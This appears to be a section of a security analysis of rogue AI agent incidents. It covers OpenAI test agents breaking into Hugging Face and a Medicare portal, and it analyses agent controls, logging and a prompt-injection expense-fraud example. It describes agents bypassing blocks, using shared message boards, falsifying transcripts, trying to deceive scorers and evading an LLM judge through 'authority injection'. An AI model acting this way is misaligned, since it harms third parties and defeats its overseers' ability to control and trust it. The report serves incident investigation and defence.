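| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads responders to begin stopping the test |
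| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Detection and attribution both worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders connected the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance.

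OpenAI responded more strongly on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a compromised server. It revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they had used. It then resumed cyber tests, and agents found another way out within about a day. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was open. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for using tools and channels they weren't meant to use, so rebuilding the server hadn't removed a cause of the behaviour.

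Many of the agents shared one credential for the server until the July repairs, so the account name could not show which of them had acted.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the 27 June run, as long as someone classed the alert as serious. It will also interrupt harmless experiments, but that usually does less harm than suspending a company's payments.

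OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring, in which software examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find when it made the claim, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert also reached the right people but did not stop the agents.

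### Tracing the agents from both ends

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because the log contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A company that expects to investigate agents this way needs such a model ready beforehand.

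The log recorded what the intruder had done but did not identify it. The agents had used real Hugging Face users' credentials, which they found exposed on the internet, and had worked partly through other companies' services. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It did not mention the possibility that a developer's own test had caused the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

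The link emerged from an alert on 19 July that at first seemed unrelated. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at a third company. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own evidence.

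Attribution took nine days from the first access to Hugging Face's systems and four days from the public disclosure. It depended partly on luck, because the agents had left the stolen credentials where OpenAI could find them. OpenAI's transcripts already contained references to Hugging Face, so searching them on 17 July could probably have revealed the connection three days sooner.

Hugging Face contained the damage without needing to know who the attacker was. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, then closed the vulnerability, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. But only OpenAI could switch off the agents. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model regained control of OpenAI's package server, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after that day's first alert. In that time, agents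 used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and took over one of the machines running the server.

The clean-up took even longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Quarantine is incomplete if the operator has no reliable list of every running copy.

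### What the investigators could examine

METR's team worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up the 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

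The first set had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied a broader set, and METR substantially revised its account after each further visit. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct those times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small-scale tests, but OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR wrote its report without seeing OpenAI's, so they may describe different logs or attempts. A tamper-evident log wouldn't expose entries that were false from the start. For actions that reached Hugging Face, however, an investigator could compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's own log, which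 OpenAI's agents did not write.

The message board posed a similar problem. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the server that they could have deleted messages. METR considered it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Some uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its analysis agents but was not confident that it would have detected any. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but Hugging Face's experience suggests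 that many commercial models would have refused the work.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR and OpenAI also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned remedies would help. METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

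OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions to their tasks. METR, the outside team, concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks had no solution. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would do little to prevent similar attacks, because it would not stop an agent trying to deceive the scorer.

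### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it some information. The agent bypassed the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

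Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice. OpenAI discovered the access only when the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to search its records of earlier runs. Those records made attribution easy, because a search that starts from an agent's own transcript already identifies the agent. The rest of the delay was in telling the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from government e-mails and text messages released on 23 November:

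- By 12 August, 54 days after the access in Australian time, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days after that, OpenAI e-mailed an address meant for security tips from the public.
- The agency's security staff saw the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the notification.

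Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted the delay was a mistake and agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail. An early warning would have needed only the name of the server, the date and the weakness the agent had used. While OpenAI waited, the agency had no warning of a weakness that other attackers could also have exploited.

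The table compares these two cases with the earlier takeover of OpenAI's package server. Attribution times start at the first access, or at administrator access for the package server.

| | Package server | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Hugging Face's monitoring | OpenAI, searching old runs |
| Time to attribution | About a day | Nine days | Up to 54 days |
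| Control that worked | Network monitoring | Anomaly detection and replacing credentials | Stored records of agents' runs |
| Control that was missing | A rule for stopping the test | A quick way to match evidence between companies | Detection at the portal and prompt notification |

Attribution was fastest where the agents' operator was also the victim and held all the records. This is one reason to expect slow attribution when one company's agents harm another company.

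Knowing which company ran the agents has not settled who is liable. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare access broke the law and investigating why its own systems missed the breach.

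The Australian government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. The November documents suggest that such a rule should specify a recipient as well as a deadline, because an e-mail sent within a day could still have waited in a public inbox over a weekend.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. Its search covered billions of training and evaluation runs. These two figures are a poor basis for estimating how common such incidents are.

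The count is incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The number of organisations affected is also not the number of incidents, because one run can affect several organisations and several runs can affect the same one. If 100 incidents are known, the total would be 200 if companies find and disclose half of them, or 2,000 if they find and disclose one in twenty. Nobody knows the actual share, and the Medicare case shows that an incident can stay hidden when neither side is looking for it.

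The unit of counting also matters, because the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700 rogue agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, so 700 would be between just under 1% and 7% of them. But agents recruited one another, so the 700 failures were not independent, and many of the agents might never have attacked anything without the message board.

A rate from these tests would not apply to agents in ordinary use either. The agents at Hugging Face had reduced safeguards, unusually long working times and, in many cases, impossible tasks. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100. A deployed agent may have other weaknesses, such as access to a customer's passwords, so the lower figure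 doesn't measure its overall risk.

The available cases show that the behaviour extends beyond one test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR also cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

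### The case for independent investigations

In July, METR proposed that AI companies should systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. A security investigation usually establishes how an intruder got in and what it took. METR also wants investigators to find out why the agents did it, including whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without those answers, a company may close the route that one group of agents used but leave the next group with the same tendencies, much as OpenAI did in early July.

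According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need four kinds of access:

- the models involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts or the original test environments;
- interviews with staff;
- the training data, so that they can check how often similar behaviour occurred there.

For a deeper investigation, a developer could also retrain a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

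At OpenAI, METR had most of the relevant transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It had no access to the main model and did not investigate the training. It could therefore describe the agents' actions and stated reasons, but could not test what caused the behaviour. OpenAI's own review found that agents' attempts to probe their environment increased during training. METR wants outsiders to be able to check findings like this.

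Independent investigators can work on a company's premises, as METR's did, despite two practical objections. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner. Transcripts of a successful attack can also help other attackers, so a company has good reason to restrict who sees them and what those people publish.

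Dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to overcome. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that it received no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, and that the redactions hid nothing important beyond what the report notes. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement in drafting and redaction. Mandatory reporting would require companies to disclose incidents, but would not by itself give outsiders access to the model or let them choose which weeks to examine.

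## Which control addresses which threat class?

Controls that limit what agents can do prevent much of the harm from rogue agents (T13) and human attacks (T14), while logs and separate identities mainly help investigators deal with repudiation (T8). Where a control sits also matters. In the expense fraud example below, a spending limit cuts the loss from €44,100 to €4,900, but it saves nothing if it relies on the agent or log that the attacker has reached.

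### OWASP's two playbooks

OWASP groups its countermeasures into six playbooks. Playbook 1 covers repudiation, along with manipulated goals (T6) and misaligned behaviour (T7). It calls for cryptographic logging, immutable audit trails and real-time detection of anomalies in agents' decisions. It also calls for operators to log every time a person overrules an agent, and to flag high-risk requests that the system denied and later approved.

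Playbook 6 covers rogue agents, human attacks and communication poisoning (T12). Its preventive steps include authenticated messages, task segmentation, quotas and multiple approvals for important decisions. If an agent looks suspicious, the operator isolates it and revokes its privileges. The playbook also includes continuous monitoring.

The playbook doesn't separate the controls for rogue agents from those for human attacks, although some work much better for one than the other. For example, isolating a rogue agent stops it from acting, but when a fraudster has deceived an honest agent, isolating that agent leaves the fraudster free to deceive another.

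OWASP's labels for its steps (proactive, reactive and detective) are a poor guide to what a control does. Immutable logs are labelled detective, but they reveal fraud only if someone reads them. Playbook 3 also applies the detective label to automatically suspending agents that consume too many resources, although suspension is containment. None of the labels covers attribution or deterrence, two of the main reasons to protect a log.

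### Does the message log need protection too?

Playbook 6 calls for logging messages between agents but not for making the log tamper-evident. Playbooks 1 and 5 require immutable audit trails, so a team that followed the whole document would probably protect its message logs too, but a team that followed only Playbook 6 because it was worried about rogue agents might not.

The gap matters a lot for investigations, because the messages may be the only evidence of how a request travelled between agents, and an attacker who controls one of those agents has a reason to change the messages. Live monitoring is little affected, since a monitor can read a message before anyone edits the log.

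Playbook 6's requirement for message authentication partly fills the gap. If each agent signs its messages with its own private key and the log keeps the signatures, an attacker can't alter another agent's message unnoticed but can still delete it. Ge's design instead uses a secret key for authentication (HMAC). If the sender and receiver share that key, either could have produced the message, so the HMAC wouldn't settle a dispute between them over who did.

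The simplest remedy is to put messages into the same hash chain as actions. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* similarly requires its system to capture every governance-relevant event and link audit records by hashes.

### Controls and their effects

In the table, bold marks a control that OWASP assigns to the threat class, either in a playbook or in its description of the threat. The other pairings are inferences from how the controls work. All the effects are also inferences, because OWASP doesn't use these categories.

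| Control | Repudiation (T8) | Rogue agents (T13) | Human attacks (T14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident or write-once action log | **Prevents or detects tampering; attributes; deters** | Attributes | Attributes; deters |
| Log of messages between agents | Attributes | **Detects; attributes** | **Detects; attributes** |
| Behavioural monitoring | **Detects** | **Detects** | **Detects** |
| Message authentication | Attributes | **Prevents impersonation** | **Prevents impersonation** |
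| Task segmentation and delegation limits | – | **Contains** | **Prevents; contains** |
| Multiple approvals | – | **Prevents** | **Prevents** |
| Quotas | – | **Contains** | **Contains** |
| Isolation and revocation | – | **Contains** | **Contains** |
| Hard limits on actions, such as spending | – | **Prevents; contains** | Prevents; contains |
| Separate agent identities and delegation records | Attributes; deters | Attributes | Attributes; deters |
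| User's approval of each payment | Attributes | Prevents | Prevents, unless the user is the attacker |
| Comparison with the bank's records | Detects missing entries | Detects unlogged payments | – |

OWASP recommends identity checks and user approval of payments, but in playbooks for other threats, so a company that read only Playbooks 1 and 6 would miss both. Only logs and identities appear as deterrents, and they mainly deter employees.

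OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and the EU AI Act. It can help a company find controls it already has to maintain, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

### One fraud by three routes

Suppose an expense system has four agents. An intake agent reads invoices, an approval agent checks them against the travel and spending policy, a payment agent instructs the payment service, and a logging agent keeps the records. Any claim of €5,000 or more goes to a manager. A fraudster who wants €44,100 splits it into nine claims of €4,900.

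If the system compares each claim with the limit separately, all nine go through. If it instead keeps a running total for each recipient's bank account, the first payment brings the total to €4,900 and the second claim would raise it to €9,800, so the second claim goes to the manager. The table shows the loss assuming that the manager refuses the second claim, all the money goes to one account, and no other control acts.

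| Where the system keeps the total | Claimant deceives the agents | Attacker controls the approval agent | Logging agent deletes entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No running total | €44,100 | €44,100 | €44,100 |
| Approval agent's memory | €4,900 | €44,100 | €4,900 |
| The log | €4,900 | €4,900 | €44,100 |
| Payment service's own ledger | €4,900 | €4,900 | €4,900 |

Only the payment service's ledger works in all three cases, because none of the three attacks reaches it. But if the service checks nine simultaneous claims before adding any of them to the total, each will appear to be the first. The service should therefore reserve the money when it checks a claim rather than when it pays.

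#### A claimant deceives the agents

An employee uploads nine invoices from a supplier she secretly controls. Hidden text in each invoice claims that the purchasing department has verified the supplier.

At intake, limiting the agent's messages to fixed fields stops the hidden text but not the false invoice details. Message authentication doesn't help, because the messages between the agents are genuine. A second approval agent would also accept the claims if it saw only these details, but it could reject them by checking whether the purchasing department had a contract with the supplier.

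At the payment stage, the running total stops the second claim. OWASP's requirement for explicit user approval would not stop it, because the user is the one committing the fraud. The log links the claims to her account, which gives the company evidence for recovering the money.

The first €4,900 still gets through. She could get more by using several bank accounts or by waiting. If the total covers 30 days, she could file one claim every 31 days without exceeding the limit, and filing all nine would take about eight months. A monitor could look for repeated claims just below €5,000, although some of these would be honest.

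#### An attacker controls the approval agent

In this version, an outsider has planted instructions in the approval agent's memory. The agent can now fabricate approvals for claims that nobody submitted, so these claims never pass through the intake controls. Its messages carry valid signatures.

The payment service can block invented approvals by requiring a matching claim signed by the intake agent. The attacker then has to submit nine claims as well. The service also has to enforce the €5,000 limit itself, because if the approval agent decides which claims need a manager, the attacker can have it approve €44,100 at once.

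User approval helps against this attack if the claims are in an honest employee's name, because she can refuse to confirm a payment she never requested. If the attacker submits claims through an account he controls and uses nine bank accounts, neither user approval nor the running total will stop him. Monitoring might still reveal that the agent has stopped consulting the spending policy. If the operator isolates the agent after three payments, the company loses €14,700 and saves €29,400.

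The log correctly identifies the approval agent, but without a record of writes to the agent's memory, it doesn't lead to the outsider who planted the instructions.

#### The logging agent deletes the evidence

This version follows OWASP's expense case: each invoice contains an instruction for the logging agent to delete the claim from the log after payment.

If the system calculates the running total from the log, every deletion resets the total to zero, and all nine payments go through. A fault in an accountability control then disables a preventive one. The best protection is for ordinary software to write the log to storage that no agent can delete from, so that the instruction has no effect.

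If the logging agent can delete entries, an anchored hash chain will reveal the gap, but only after the payment has been made. To find payments that the agent never logged, the company has to compare the log with its bank statement. The statement won't show who approved them, so investigators would have to look for the approvals in the other agents' stored messages.

### A measured test of layered controls

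Ge's March 2026 paper tested a design that combines four layers:

- A sandbox isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine, which contains harm.
- A judge, which is a separate language model, compares each proposed tool call with the user's task and allows or blocks it.
- Short-lived tokens limit each agent to the permissions for its current subtask, and the agents authenticate the data they exchange.
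- An append-only log records every tool call and its result for later attribution.

Of the 1,081 tool calls in the test set, 504 were harmless, 457 resulted from prompt injection or poisoned documents, and 120 came from malicious plug-ins that did more than they had declared. GPT-4o mini generated the examples in Chinese and translated them into English. Ge checked the labels on a tenth of them by hand.

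The table shows results for the judge alone, with Chinese before English. In the last row, GPT-4o mini reviewed the calls that Qwen3.5-9B had blocked, and a call stayed blocked only if GPT-4o mini agreed.

| Judge | Injection and poisoning blocked (%) | Harmless calls blocked (%) | Malicious plug-ins blocked (%) | Median delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 / 95.0 | 34.1 / 23.7 | 77.5 / 77.5 | 1,981 / 2,166 |
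| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2 / 98.5 | 9.7 / 20.1 | 77.5 / 88.3 | 883 / 1,163 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 / 95.4 | 3.2 / 12.3 | 75.0 / 94.2 | 1,023 / 1,127 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o mini | 91.9 / 92.6 | 1.9 / 6.7 | Not tested | 2,779 / 3,001 |

Malicious plug-ins were harder to catch because they did the requested job but also did something harmful, such as sending a copy of a file elsewhere. The English results for them may also overstate interception, which was 12 to 18 percentage points lower on 40 attacks written in English instead of translated.

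Ge then ran 100 of the English calls through all four layers. The system blocked 48 of 50 malicious calls and 8 of 50 harmless ones, and every block came from the judge. The 96% interception rate is therefore evidence that the judge works, but it doesn't show that combining layers helps. The other layers added only about 18 milliseconds. The test didn't measure how much harm the sandbox would have contained when the judge let a malicious call through.

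The attacks also differ from the three classes here. None involved an attempt to alter the log or pass a request through a chain of agents. The judge checked one task and one tool call at a time, so it would probably have approved all nine €4,900 payments, because each matches its own claim.

Ge's threat model excludes adaptive attackers, who would learn how the judge works and adjust their attacks. This exclusion seems to matter, because in a small trial of 30 handwritten evasion attempts, interception fell to 50% for GPT-4o mini and 63% for each of the two Qwen models in the table. The judges still caught most calls disguised as part of the task, but only 30% to 50% of those that used "authority injection". These rates are rough because there were only ten examples of each type, but invoking authority is an obvious tactic for someone exploiting trust between agents.

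GPT-4o mini caught all 100 attacks taken from InjecAgent, an independent benchmark, and Qwen3.5-9B caught 99. Ge treats these results as an upper bound because the judge saw each harmful call in isolation instead of within a longer exchange. Newer models may be better judges than the small or older ones in this study, but their performance against adaptive attackers would need a separate test.

### What the Agent Control Standard adds

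OWASP's playbooks recommend controls without specifying how to connect them to an agent's software. On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced the donation of the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which addresses this. It defines how agent platforms should provide hooks, which let other software inspect an agent's next step and intervene. A company could write a rule once and enforce it across agents built with different frameworks.

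A draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard describes a separate "Guardian Agent" that receives each step and returns one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. OWASP's closely related *Agent Observability Standard* gives an example of how modification could work. An agent requests every field for all customers, and the guardian reduces the request to the names and IDs of 100 of them.

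The draft requires a hook before each tool call, which is the right place to enforce a payment limit. It only recommends hooks for starting another agent or writing to memory, although rogue agents and human attacks often spread through these steps. It also requires a hash chain, but in the basic version the chain need not cover the content of a request, so someone could change a logged payment from €4,900 to €490 without breaking the chain. An optional audit profile fixes this, and other profiles add digital signatures and labels showing where data came from. Those labels could help a payment agent distinguish a user's instruction from text in an invoice.

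*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, from Pillar Security, which is involved in the standard, presents these options as a way for teams to adopt only what they need. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim of compliance unless the seller lists the profiles. Extending MCP and A2A themselves to support denying and modifying actions is also planned only for version 3 of the Agent Control Standard, according to a published roadmap.

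The standard launched on 28 May, according to TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (2026). 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* quotes a co-creator who is chief technology officer of the security vendor Zenity, but states that no single company owns the specification. The standard provides a common way to deliver verdicts but doesn't make them correct. A guardian that examined each €4,900 claim separately would still allow all nine.

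Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a different project with the same abbreviation, defines eight points for checking policies. It also covers what should happen if a check itself fails, which matters if an attacker can overload the software that performs the check.

### What the controls cost

**Delay.** Ge's system would add about ten seconds to an expense claim that needed ten tool calls, which hardly matters there but would be awkward in a spoken conversation. Limiting Qwen3.5-9B's reply to ten tokens (short pieces of text) cut its median delay on the Chinese examples from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds and left its interception rate almost unchanged at 96.3%. Operators can save more time by sending only high-risk calls to the judge.

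**Storage.** Complete model inputs can take up a lot of space. Suppose agents share a conversation that gains 1,000 words at each of 100 steps, and every step reads the whole conversation. Storing each input in full would take

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000 \text{ words}.$$

Storing only the new text at each step would take 100,000 words, about a fiftieth as much. The log would then need to record which earlier pieces each agent received, because agents don't always see the whole conversation.

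Logs can expose sensitive data. An expense log, for example, can reveal where employees travelled, whom they met and whether they claimed medical costs. A sample entry in the Agent Observability Standard records an agent's reasoning and its access to customers' personal information, so anyone who broke into such a log could see both. *Agent Audit Trail*, an Internet-Draft by Sharif, proposes hashing inputs and outputs to protect privacy. Hashing alone doesn't hide short values well, because a computer can try every possibility. There are fewer than 500,000 possible amounts below €5,000, so it could hash them all and find the match almost immediately. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but investigators still need the original text stored somewhere with restricted access.

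**Wrongful blocking and quarantine.** If 1% of tool calls are malicious, Ge's two-stage judge would be right in only 12.3% of the English calls it blocked. Stopping an action is worth the cost on average if

$$pL > (1-p)C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the alarm is real, $L$ is the loss avoided and $C$ is the cost of a mistaken stop. With $p = 0.123$, the loss avoided has to be at least 7.1 times the cost of a mistake.

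If holding one payment for review costs €20 in staff time, it is worthwhile for any potential loss above about €143, and a €4,900 claim is well above that. If suspending the payment agent would cost €2,000 in late payments and extra work, the loss avoided would have to exceed about €14,300. Eight remaining fraudulent claims, worth €39,200, would justify suspension, but holding all eight for review would cost only €160. Suspension makes more sense when the agent can do harm that the company can't hold for review, such as writing false instructions into memory that other agents share.
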